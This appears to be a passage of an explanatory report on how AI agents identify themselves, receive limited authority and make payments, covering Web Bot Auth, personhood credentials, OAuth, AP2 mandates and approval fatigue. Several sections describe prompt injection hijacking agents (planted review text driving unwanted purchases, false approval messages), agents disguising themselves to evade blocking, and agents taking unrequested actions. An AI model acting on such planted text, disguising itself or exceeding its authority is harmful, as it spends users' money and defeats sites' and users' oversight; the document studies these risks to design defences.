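The European Banking Authority (EBA) would be the most natural body to write specific rules for agents. It has to draft new technical standards on SCA and its exemptions within a year of the regulation entering into force. Under the Council's text, it must consider both fraud risk and innovation. Osborne Clarke wrote in March that EU or national authorities might eventually issue guidance on agents' payments.

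The UK can set its own rules separately. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. She said the biggest issues include consent to multiple transactions and liability for wrong or fraudulent ones. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has said that accountability must remain clear when firms use agents.

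The FCA then published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Pinsent Masons expects the FCA to respond by re-examining which activities need its authorisation, which matters to developers whose agents handle payments. According to Freshfields, the Treasury can also designate an AI provider as a critical third party if a failure there could threaten the financial system. The provider would then have to follow extra rules.

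In October 2026, the FCA announced plans for a framework on agentic finance. *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and the execution of transactions. Until it exists, a UK bank that receives a code from an agent has to apply rules written for customers who type the code themselves.

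## How an agent can identify itself to a website

A bank or shop can apply separate rules to AI agents only if it knows which visitors are agents. An agent that passes a CAPTCHA or enters its user's two-factor code looks like a person. It could instead identify itself with every request and let the site decide how to treat it. A restaurant would then see that OpenAI's browser agent is trying to book a table for four on Friday, and could accept the booking, limit how often the agent checks for tables, or block it.

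Agents already have two ways to identify themselves, and both work badly. They can put a name in the user-agent string, but anyone can copy it. Their operators can also publish the internet addresses the agents use. But many agents run on rented computers, and Gaddamanugu points out on the Amazon Web Services security blog that thousands of separate programs on such computers can share the same addresses.

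### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth adds a signature that is very hard to fake. It is a draft protocol at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Like a passkey, it uses a private key to make signatures and a public key to check them, but the keys belong to whoever operates the agent, not to the user. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

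1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one, usually at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent adds three lines to each request. They contain the address of the operator's keys, the signature, and a description of what the signature covers and when it expires.
3. The site fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and uses it to check the signature.
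4. If the signature is valid, the site applies whatever policy it has for that operator. It can allow, limit or block the agent, or just log the visit.

The signature has to cover the name of the site, so the restaurant can't copy it and pose as the agent at a bank. It doesn't have to cover anything else about the booking. Someone who got hold of a minimal signature could attach it to any request to the same restaurant until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can limit this reuse by also signing the page address and the type of request. The signature still doesn't cover what the agent typed into a form unless the agent adds a digest of it, so a valid signature may not prove how many seats the agent asked for.

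The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can only remove the key from its own website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example. If the operator's website goes down, sites without a copy of the key can't check the signature. Meunier and Major advise those sites to treat the request as unverified rather than forged.

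### Who signs and who checks

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, announced the first drafts in May 2025 (Meunier, 2025). The current version became an official document of the IETF's working group on September 1, 2026. It is still a work in progress and will expire on March 5, 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

Companies began adopting the protocol before the standard was finished. OpenAI signs the requests its cloud browser makes. Casper (2025) announced in *Cloudflare & Browserbase* that Browserbase, which rents out browsers for AI agents, would adopt the protocol too. AWS offers signing as a preview feature in a similar product, AgentCore Browser, according to *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*. Google has been more cautious. It signs only some of its agents' requests and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well, according to its *Authenticate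 requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*.

Most sites don't need to check signatures themselves, because their firewall provider can do it. Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security all offer this, and DataDome's *Web Bot Auth* describes the same service. In November 2025, AWS made its firewall allow verified agents automatically (AWS, 2025). Site operators should find out what "verified" means, though, because AWS also gives that status to some agents that don't sign anything but come from a documented range of IP addresses.

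Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much signing reduces CAPTCHAs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) mentions the reduction in its title but gives no figure. Running the same thousand tasks with signing on and then off would be easy, so the lack of a figure is a little suspicious.

The effect of signing must depend on which sites an agent visits. AWS says that a growing number of sites protected by Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security allow verified agents by default, so signing should help there. It may do less on sites that use Google's reCAPTCHA, which AWS doesn't list. Zhen and Hamilton (2025) wrote in *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA* that Google was integrating Web Bot Auth, but they didn't say how a signature would affect a visitor's score.

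### What the signature doesn't show

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key signed the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request, and that the protocol doesn't authenticate users. The restaurant therefore doesn't learn which user wants the table, or whether she agreed to the booking. If a prompt injection has taken over the agent, its requests still carry valid signatures.

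Casper writes that Web Bot Auth will let Browserbase "assert the good intentions" of its customers. Browserbase can vouch for customers it has checked, but the signature proves only that Browserbase is vouching for them, so the site must rely on Browserbase's checks. hCaptcha's *How to Verify an AI Agent* more carefully separates identifying an agent from establishing what it may do, and recommends a new decision when, for example, an agent that was browsing a catalogue tries to change the delivery address.

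An agent that identifies itself may still ignore the site owner's requests. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated visitors should avoid. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for fetching pages at a user's request obey it, but that Google's agent doesn't. Site owners who want to keep Google's agent out have to block it.

A signature from an unknown operator gives a site very little reason to trust the agent, because an operator with a bad reputation can publish new keys at a new address and start again. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

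### Telling one platform's users apart

Suppose 50,000 people use the same company's agent, and one of them posts spam. If every request carries the company's signature, a site may have no better option than to block all 50,000.

Google's reCAPTCHA team raised this problem at an IETF meeting in July 2025. Its slides, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), propose that sites should be able to tell a platform's users apart by pseudonym. The team did not want to know who the users were, but wanted each to have a separate reputation so that sites "don't penalize everyone for the bad actions of a few".

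The slides don't specify a method, but one is fairly simple. The operator could compute a pseudonym from the user's account number, the site's name and a secret only the operator holds. The restaurant would see the same pseudonym each time she came back, while a florist would see a different one, so the two couldn't use the pseudonyms to match their records of her. The operator would still know who she was and which sites she used.

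The reCAPTCHA team also wanted sites to be able to tell an operator when one of its users misbehaved. Operators would have a reason to listen, because bad users damage the whole platform's reputation. The current draft includes neither the pseudonyms nor this feedback.

As a partial solution for businesses, AWS plans to give each AgentCore customer its own keys once the protocol is final. A supplier could then let one finance company's agents make 100 requests a minute, forbid them to open accounts, and block all other agents.

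How well pseudonyms prevent abuse depends on how hard the platform makes it for one person to open many accounts. Zhen and Hamilton describe a product launch where 10,000 customers each send an agent to buy one item, while a scalper sends 10,000 agents to buy the entire stock. With pseudonyms, the shop can limit each user to one item. But if the platform lets anyone with an email address open an account, the scalper can open 10,000 accounts and still buy the entire stock.

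### Proving that one person is behind an agent

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about her. It relies on AI being unable, as they think it is, to pass as a person offline or to break modern cryptography.

A government or another trusted body would issue the credential. It might check a person's passport or tax number, confirm that she doesn't already have a credential, and certify a secret stored on her phone. When a site requires proof, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a certified secret without revealing which one. The phone also gives the site a pseudonym that is the same each time for that site and different everywhere else. The site can recognise her when she returns, but it can't find out her name, even with the issuer's help.

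An agent could carry such a proof for its user. If the agent misbehaved, the site could suspend her pseudonym, and she couldn't use the same credential to open another account. The restaurant could ban a customer who kept missing bookings her agent had made, but it couldn't bill her because it still wouldn't know who she was.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that no single body controls access. This loosens the limit a little, because one person could hold a credential from each issuer. If the shop in Zhen and Hamilton's example accepted five issuers and sold one item per credential, the scalper could buy five items himself. To buy 10,000, he would need the credentials of about 2,000 people.

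World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has built a similar system for agents, called AgentKit. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* covers the first release, in March 2026. According to Browserbase, which accepts the proof, a device called the Orb first scans a person's irises in a one-time biometric check. She then registers a digital wallet in AgentBook, a public record that links wallets to verified people. Her agent signs its requests with the wallet's key, and the site looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

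AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, uses the lookup to give each verified person three free emails, no matter how many agents they have. After that, their agents pay one cent per email.

World tested the idea in June by offering 500 hats to verified people's agents, one per person. Unchained reports that buyers in four countries claimed all 500, and that creating extra agents didn't let anyone claim extra hats. The test shows that agents can use the proof in a real checkout. It is weak evidence about how well the system resists fraud, because few criminals would put much effort into getting a hat.

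### If someone lends or sells the proof

A person can pass the check honestly and then let someone else's agent use the result. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for spammers. They recommend that credentials expire or that holders periodically verify themselves again.

AgentKit seems more exposed to this. Browserbase describes the wallet's registration as a one-time transaction, so a person who later sells the wallet's key also sells the proof, unless World or the site asks for another check. A thief who steals the key gets the proof too, and the victim may find out only when a shop tells her she has already bought the one hat she is allowed.

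Limits on each person's use make lending a proof of personhood less attractive, because the lender uses up her own allowance and may lose her access if the borrower misbehaves. They also raise the price of a borrowed proof. A scalper who makes $60 on each ticket could pay people $20 apiece for their proofs and still keep $40. But a solved CAPTCHA costs him half a cent at most, so the personhood check would make each attempt at least 4,000 times more expensive.

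The table compares what a site learns from each method.

| What the site learns | Signature only | Signature with a pseudonym for each user | Personhood proof only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which operator's agent this is | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether this user has visited before | No | Yes, if she uses the same account | Yes, if she uses the same credential |
| Whether many agents belong to one person | No | Only if she uses one account for them all | Yes, within the limits of each issuer, unless people lend or sell their proofs |
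| The user's name | No | No | No |
| Whether the user agreed to this action | No | No | No |

Zhen and Hamilton describe a check in which the user would scan a QR code with her phone to show that a person is there. This is a handover to the user, so like other handovers it works only if she is awake.

### Privacy

A signature from a large operator reveals little about any one user, but someone who runs her own agent may be identifiable from its signature. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to an individual, because sites could use it to track her. Yet in one of their examples, an agent run by a woman called Alice publishes its keys at an address containing her name. If that agent signed every request, every site it visited could identify it as Alice's, and the sites could compare their records.

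AgentKit may make its users easy to track, even though it doesn't name them. As AgentLair describes it, a service looks up the wallet and receives an anonymous ID for the person behind it. If every service receives the same ID, two services can tell that they share a customer. Adler and colleagues' design is meant to prevent this. Browserbase also lets people use the same wallet for payments, which appear on a public blockchain. A user who is concerned about tracking should at least keep a separate wallet for payments.

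Adler and colleagues also worry that some people could not get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on passports would exclude them, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. The likely alternative, though, is for sites to demand a passport scan from everyone, which is worse for privacy and excludes the same people. This argument for credentials is strongest if sites ask for proof of personhood only where one person using many accounts would do real harm, as in a ticket sale, and not at every login.

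### Gatekeepers

Anyone can publish a key, so in principle a student's homemade agent can sign its requests just as OpenAI's does. But whether sites then let the agent in depends on a few large companies. If a site keeps its firewall's default settings, the firewall's provider in effect decides which agents get in. AWS automatically registers its customers' agents with Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security, while a small developer may have to approach each of them. The two people who wrote the draft work at Cloudflare and Google, and Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded a company that vouches for agents.

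The older methods weren't easier for small developers, however. Meunier and Major point out that buying a dedicated block of internet addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, whereas publishing a key costs almost nothing. Sites can also check signatures without any provider's help. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let each agent publish its purpose and how many requests it expects to make. Sites would then have information besides a large company's list, though a dishonest operator could publish a false description of its agent.

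### Whether honesty pays

The most serious practical problem with signing is that it makes an agent easy to block. Perplexity faced this problem with Amazon, which could have blocked its agent if the agent had carried a distinct label.

As a rough estimate, signing helps an agent get in only if the share of sites that accept signed agents is greater than the share of disguised, unsigned agents that get past detection. In Roundtable's test, detection rates for bots of all kinds ranged from 33% to 87%. If sites blocked unsigned agents at these rates, more than 67% of sites would have to accept signed agents for signing to help against the weakest detector, and more than 13% against the strongest.

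This leaves out the legal risk of disguising an agent after a site has objected to it, which should matter a lot to a large company. It also leaves out any suspicion that falls on agents that don't sign their requests. Adler and colleagues expect that once trustworthy agents can easily prove that a real person backs them, sites will distrust agents that don't. But Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything. For now they are right, because most unsigned requests come from ordinary people's browsers, and a site that treated them all as suspect would lose its customers.

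Site operators can do more than agent developers to get agents to identify themselves. A restaurant that blocks every agent that identifies itself will serve only the agents it mistakes for people. If it instead lets agents that sign their requests book without a CAPTCHA, developers have a reason to sign, and the restaurant can still limit each agent operator to a sensible number of requests.

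## Giving an agent limited authority of its own

A delegated credential shows a grocer whether a customer sent an agent and what she allows it to do, whereas a signed request can only identify the company that runs the agent. The customer passes the grocer's login check herself, and the grocer then gives the agent its own credential, which records who authorised it, what it may do and when the permission ends. The agent never needs her password, codes or fingerprint.

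Giving an agent its own limited authority already works well for one agent and one service. It works less well when agents pass work to other agents, and cancelling a permission can take longer than an agent needs to misuse it. Several companies have designed payment mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy, but most of these designs are still specifications.

### Logging in once with OAuth

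Many services issue delegated credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. Suppose a user wants her agent to look at her past grocery orders and fill a basket:

1. The agent sends her to the grocer's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, called the scope. It also sends a digest of a secret it has just made up.
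2. She logs in on that page, using whatever password, code or passkey the grocer requires.
3. The page shows her the scope, and she approves or refuses it.
4. If she approves, the grocer returns a short-lived code. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, and has to reveal the secret from step 1 to do so. A thief who intercepts the code doesn't know the secret and can't use it.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The grocer checks that the token hasn't expired and that its scope covers the request.

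*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls this the main way for consumer agents to get delegated authority. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. If a prompt injection takes over this agent, the agent can fill the basket with nonsense, but it can't place the order or change her password, because she didn't authorize it to do either.

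The protection depends on the user completing steps 2 and 3 herself. An agent that controls her browser could click "approve" once she has logged in, so the approval page should open on her phone or in a window the agent can't operate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside services, has a proposed feature that sends the user to a trusted web page for such steps. MCP also lets services request information from the user through the agent's software, which NIST points out could be used to ask for her password. MCP's documentation warns against using these requests for sensitive information.

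Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft, but an agent that works overnight has to keep renewing its token. A ten-minute token that the grocer renews for a month gives the agent a month's access. How long the grocer keeps renewing the token therefore matters more to the user than the token's lifetime.

Many tokens also work for whoever holds them. NIST recommends tying a token to a private key, so that the agent must prove it has the key each time it uses the token. A thief who copies the token out of a log file then can't use it, but a thief who controls the agent still can, because the agent has the key.

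These permissions work only if the grocer offers an OAuth connection. As South notes, an agent that clicks around a website in the user's logged-in session bypasses them. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a design meant to give websites a common, better way to let agents in. It comes from Meta and the software company Sierra, whose partners include Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. An agent can start as a guest, for example to check stock. Once the customer signs in, she gives it either read-only access or permission to make changes. The business decides whether the agent uses its website, a direct software connection or the business's own agent.

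### A token with two names in it

When an agent logs in with its user's password and changes her delivery address while she is asleep, the grocer records the change as hers. A token that names both the user and the agent is better. Its *sub* field identifies the user who gave the authority, and its *act* field identifies the agent using it. The grocer can then record which agent changed the address and on whose authority.

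An agent can get such a token through a procedure called token exchange. It sends the login server a token for the user and one for itself, and the server issues a new token that identifies both the user and the agent. The new token can carry fewer permissions than the user's token.

Developers have had the basic tools for this for years, but they are still working out how to use them for agents. South cites a draft proposal, "OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users", which produces a token that names both the user and the agent. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), another draft, requires a user to delegate authority to an agent acting for her, and calls for keeping her identity in the decisions and records that follow.

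The agent's name is only useful if the grocer can find out who is behind the agent. MCP has relied on a method that lets any program register itself with a service and receive an identity. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous agents with no link to a developer. One proposed remedy is for developers to publish each agent's details at a web address they control, much as operators publish their keys for Web Bot Auth.

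### Permissions with amounts and recipients

A scope such as "make payments" is too broad, because it lets an agent that only needs to pay €42 pay €4,200. NIST says worries about broad, fixed scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a permission include details. With it, an agent can ask a bank for permission to make one payment of €42 to one grocer. The bank can show the user those details on its approval page and refuse any payment that doesn't match.

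Few people want to write permissions in this form. South suggests that the user give an instruction in ordinary words, such as "help me with the report, but don't access confidential data", and that AI translate it into rules that conventional software enforces. In South's version, the user approves the plain instruction, but it would be safer to show her the rules too, since a translation mistake could give the agent far more authority than she asked for.

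It can also be hard to know in advance what an agent will need. A user who says "sort out my trip to Lisbon" hasn't chosen an airline or a hotel, so she can't name the recipients. One of NIST's open questions, according to Booth and colleagues, is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. One practical answer is to start with narrow permissions and let the agent ask for more.

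### Asking the user's phone

An OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an agent ask for more permission after the user has left. Suppose a user has allowed her agent to spend up to €50 on a train ticket, but the last seat costs €65. The agent asks the rail company's login server for approval. The server sends a request to her phone, where she approves or refuses it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The agent can look for a hotel while it waits.

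The agent learns the result in one of three ways. It can check with the server every so often, the server can notify it that a decision is ready, or the server can send it the decision directly.

With CIBA, the user's approval goes from her phone to the server, so the agent has no code to read and type, as it would with a texted code. An agent that can read her messages still can't approve its own request unless it also controls the device or app that receives it.

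The request can include a short message explaining what the agent wants, which South sees as a way for agents to give users more context. But a hijacked agent could write "Train to Lisbon, €65" while asking for something else. The rail company should generate the text the user sees from the transaction it is about to carry out, and treat the agent's explanation only as a comment.

CIBA works well for approvals that can wait. If a request arrives at 2 a.m. and the user sees it at 7, the seat may be gone, and she would miss the trip because of the €50 limit. South proposes letting routine actions through and sending only unusual ones to her phone, since people who get too many requests stop reading them.

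### Agents that hire other agents

An agent may pass part of a job to a more specialised agent. For example, a user might let a travel agent program spend €800 on her trip. The program lets a hotel agent spend €400 of that, and the hotel agent uses a third agent, which doesn't need to spend anything, to read reviews. Each agent should get a narrower permission than the one before, and the hotel should be able to trace a booking back to the user.

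With token exchange, each agent goes back to a central server for a narrower token. That makes permissions easier to control and cancel, but every exchange takes extra time, and the agents may belong to companies that don't share a server.

Some other tokens let an agent narrow its own permission without contacting anyone. One kind, called a macaroon, uses the same sort of function as an authenticator app. Each time an agent adds a restriction, it computes

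new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

and passes on the restrictions with only the new signature. The next agent can add restrictions in the same way. It can't remove one, because it would need the old signature, and it can't work backwards to find that. The service that issued the macaroon knows the original key, so it can repeat the whole calculation and check the result.

Macaroons make permissions harder to cancel. If the user withdraws the travel agent's permission, the hotel agent may still hold a token that looks valid. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem and says there is no clear way to pass a cancellation down such a chain immediately.

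Even a single ordinary token can keep working after it is cancelled, because many services check only its signature and expiry time. An agent that makes ten requests a second can make 3,000 in five minutes, so a token lifetime that seems short for a person can be long for an agent. South suggests limiting the number of actions as well as the time. A limit of 20 requests, for example, applies however quickly the agent works.

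Other standards aim to notify services when access is cancelled. The Shared Signals Framework lets services send each other security alerts in near real time, and another protocol lets a login provider instruct a service to end a user's session. Both help only where the services have adopted them. In its March 2026 response to a NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) attributes many of the risks to how organisations manage trust, including weak ways to revoke it, rather than to token formats or encryption. Until that improves, a user who wants to stop an agent should cancel its access at the service that issued the token, because the agent's own app may be unreliable if the agent has been hijacked.

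NIST's work is still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues asked in February how to handle delegation, bind an agent's identity to a person's, and revoke an agent's keys. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. (The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the February paper used "AI".) The project will start with agents inside businesses and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so a grocer will have to wait for guidance on its customers' agents.

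### What the user signs in a payment mandate

Payments need stricter limits, because a mistake costs money straight away. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses two linked mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card.

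AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a possible attacker. The agent drafts the mandates, but the user approves them on a separate screen, which must run on conventional software with no AI model.

When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the contents and the price.
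2. The approval screen shows her the purchase and payment details. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The software behind the screen signs both mandates. Each contains a digest of the shop's record, so nobody can use the payment for a different basket.
4. A credential provider, such as her digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a token for this purchase.
5. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the basket, and the shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to it. They return signed receipts.

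Her bank then approves or declines the payment as usual. It can still require its own check, which must appear on a trusted screen, not in the agent's chat. AP2 doesn't replace strong customer authentication, and a mandate that leaves the amount open is hard to reconcile with dynamic linking.

AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout would often work just as well when the user is present. Mandates are more useful when she is absent. For these purchases, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain the agent's public key and set limits instead of listing a finished basket. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its private key and sends both sets.

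| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact basket and payment | Limits, and the agent that may act within them |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent |
| What the shop checks | The signature, and that the basket matches its own record | The same, and that the basket is within her limits |
| What the credential provider checks | The signature and the payment details | The same, and that the payment is within her limits |

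The card network may make the same checks as the credential provider. Her bank may receive the payment mandate too, but it normally won't see what she bought, because those details go only to the shop. The two mandates share a digest, so investigators can match them in a dispute. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves dispute handling to others.

In AP2, "the user signs" can mean two things. She may sign with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, or the agent's developer may sign after its own screen has recorded her consent. In the second case, the shop relies on the developer's word that she agreed. AP2 requires the developer to keep the signing key away from the agent, but a shop can't tell whether it has. For expensive purchases, a shop has good reason to prefer the outside issuer.

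### Four weeks of groceries

Suppose a user wants her agent to buy groceries from one shop for four weeks, spending at most €60 a week. She approves an open payment mandate with these limits:

- The payee is her grocer.
- Each payment is at most €60.
- The agent can use the mandate weekly, at most four times.
- The mandate expires after 28 days.

She authenticates once, and the agent can spend at most 4 × €60 = €240. The table shows what happens to eight orders, assuming refused orders don't count as uses.

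| When | Order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, week 1 | €42 from the grocer | Passes | Within every limit |
| Thursday, week 1 | €15 from the grocer, for forgotten milk and coffee | Returns to her | Only three days since the last order |
| Monday, week 2 | €63.50 from the grocer | Returns to her | Over €60 |
| Monday, week 2 | €59.50, the same basket without a €4 cheese | Passes | Within every limit |
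| Monday, week 3 | €38 from another shop | Returns to her | Wrong payee |
| Monday, week 3 | €55 from the grocer | Passes | Within every limit |
| Monday, week 4 | €59.40 from the grocer, for six jars of truffle paste | Passes | Within every limit |
| Monday, week 5 | €40 from the grocer | Returns to her | The mandate has expired |

An order that returns to her can still go through. The shop or the credential provider can send back an error that brings her to the approval screen, where she can approve that exact order as if she had been present from the start. The agent can also change the order, as it did when it dropped the cheese.

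Thursday's order fails even though it would have brought the week's spending to only €57. AP2's weekly limit controls the time between purchases, so it allows one order a week rather than any number of orders totalling up to €60. If she removed the weekly limit and set a total budget of €240, the agent could spend it all on the first day. She could instead sign four mandates in one sitting, each with a €60 budget and a one-week payment window, and the milk and coffee would then pass.

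The agent made a bad purchase in the truffle paste, perhaps because someone planted text in a product review saying it is a staple. The purchase passes every check because the shop is allowed, the price is within the limit and a week has passed. According to AP2's documentation, a prompt injection can still cause poor purchases, and the limits only cap the loss. Here the cap is €240, which is much better than exposing her whole bank balance. The planted text also can't make the agent send the money to a stranger, so the attack benefits only someone who profits from selling truffle paste.

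She might have trouble getting her money back, though. The signed records would show that she approved limits that allowed the purchase, which would help the shop more than her.

A list of acceptable products would have stopped the truffle paste. AP2 allows such lists, but its check compares the list with a single order and can't spread it over several. She could approve a new list every week, but she would then authenticate four times instead of once. That may be worthwhile for medicines, where the wrong product could do harm, but most people would probably accept the risk of an unwanted item like the truffle paste.

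The specification has two problems that affect this example. It forbids an agent to present further open mandates unless the last attempt was rejected. Read literally, this would block the second week's order after the first one succeeds, though the weekly limit presumably overrides the rule. The documentation also defines the limit on each payment in cents but gives "100.50" as an example, so a developer should make sure that €60 isn't read as €6,000.

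A hijacked agent might also send two €60 orders at the same moment, before anyone has recorded the first. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to do this, and credential providers *may* reject overlapping mandates. A provider that wants the €240 cap to hold should always reject them.

Cancelling a mandate is the remaining weak point. AP2 recommends that mandates last no longer than the task requires, and the ones in its documentation expire after an hour, but a grocery mandate has to last four weeks. AP2 also recommends that the agent's app let users manage their active mandates. If the agent has been hijacked, though, she would want to use a separate wallet or bank app, and AP2's specification doesn't cover managing mandates from there.

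### Visa, Mastercard and the FIDO Alliance

A shop could use both Visa's and Mastercard's schemes, because they deal with different parts of the problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has approved shopping agents sign their requests, much as Web Bot Auth does, which helps a shop tell them from other bots. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as a tamper-proof record of the agent activity a user has allowed. Mastercard developed it with Google, and it works with AP2.

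Visa's protocol seems closer to everyday use. Dina reports that Visa connected to ChatGPT in June 2026 so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants. That is presumably the number of merchants that accept Visa cards, not the number that have sold anything to an agent. Google has published sample programs for AP2, including one in which an agent pays by card while the user is away. These show that the design can run, but a pilot would need customers spending real money.

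Google and Mastercard have contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, which is developing payment standards for agents alongside its work on how they authenticate. Members from rivals Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, according to the Alliance. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says the group will evaluate the contributed designs and develop them further, so anything built on AP2 now will probably need to change later. In August, NIST described FIDO's work on credentials that bind an agent to its user as "still in early phases".

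| Scheme | What it is for | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Showing a shop that an agent is genuine | Connected to ChatGPT since June 2026 |
| AP2, version 0.2 | Recording and enforcing what the user approved | Published specification and sample programs |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Recording what the user approved | Specification, contributed to FIDO |
| FIDO's agent standards | Agent logins and payments across companies | In development |
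| EMVCo's framework | Sharing what the user approved among card companies | Draft open for comment |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Connecting agents to businesses | First specification due in October 2026, without payments |

EMVCo, the technical body behind chip cards, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments that could fill a gap in the grocery example. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely exchange today. The user's bank could then see that she had set a limit of €60, and question a payment of €63.50 even if the shop had missed that it was over the limit.

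A merchant may have to support several of these schemes. Stripe and Shopify have joined both Visa's protocol and the Personal Agent Protocol. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International, an Asian payments company, to make their protocols compatible. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that a single standard is unlikely to win, and that waiting for one may be the biggest mistake a merchant can make.

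A grocer can start without choosing a payment scheme, by offering an OAuth connection that lets an agent read past orders and fill a basket. The customer would then check the basket and pay. This alone would remove the agent's main reason to ask for her password.

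## Whether human approval shows intent

When an agent hands a check to its user, the site treats completion as a sign that the person wants what the agent does next. But people often approve requests out of habit, and a habitual approval is poor evidence of what they want. An approval is better evidence if the request names the action, the amount and the recipient, and the agent can't alter what the screen shows. It also helps if requests are rare and easy to refuse.

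### How often people approve without looking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming tool approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

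Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They therefore approved about 86% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users approve 97% of all requests. If the same person approved at both rates, her approval would be almost no evidence that a command was safe.

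Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated reviewer. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and people might be more careful with their own work. But many users switch the requests off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

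People outside the software industry also approve things they didn't ask for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. A $12 travel insurance add-on and a $25 airport lounge pass were each approved by about a third. Some may have liked the idea of a lounge pass, especially since the money wasn't real.

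Habituation can develop with far fewer requests than a programmer sees. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, showed 102 people roughly five app-permission warnings each weekday for three weeks. At first, participants rejected 87% of the apps with risky permissions. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%.

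The habit can also spread to a warning that someone has never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures. Some dismissed 14 routine notices before a security warning appeared. When the warning closely resembled the notices, their odds of clicking through it were 2.6 times as high as for people who saw the warning first, which corresponds to a rise from about 25% to 46%. There was no such increase when the warning looked quite different. An agent's payment requests should therefore look nothing like its requests to open a web page.

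### Prompt flooding

Attackers have exploited careless approval for years. In September 2022, an attacker repeatedly tried to log in to an Uber contractor's account with a password probably bought on the dark web. Each attempt sent the contractor a two-factor approval request. Uber's *Security update* (2022) says that the contractor eventually accepted one and that the attacker then accessed other employees' accounts and several internal tools.

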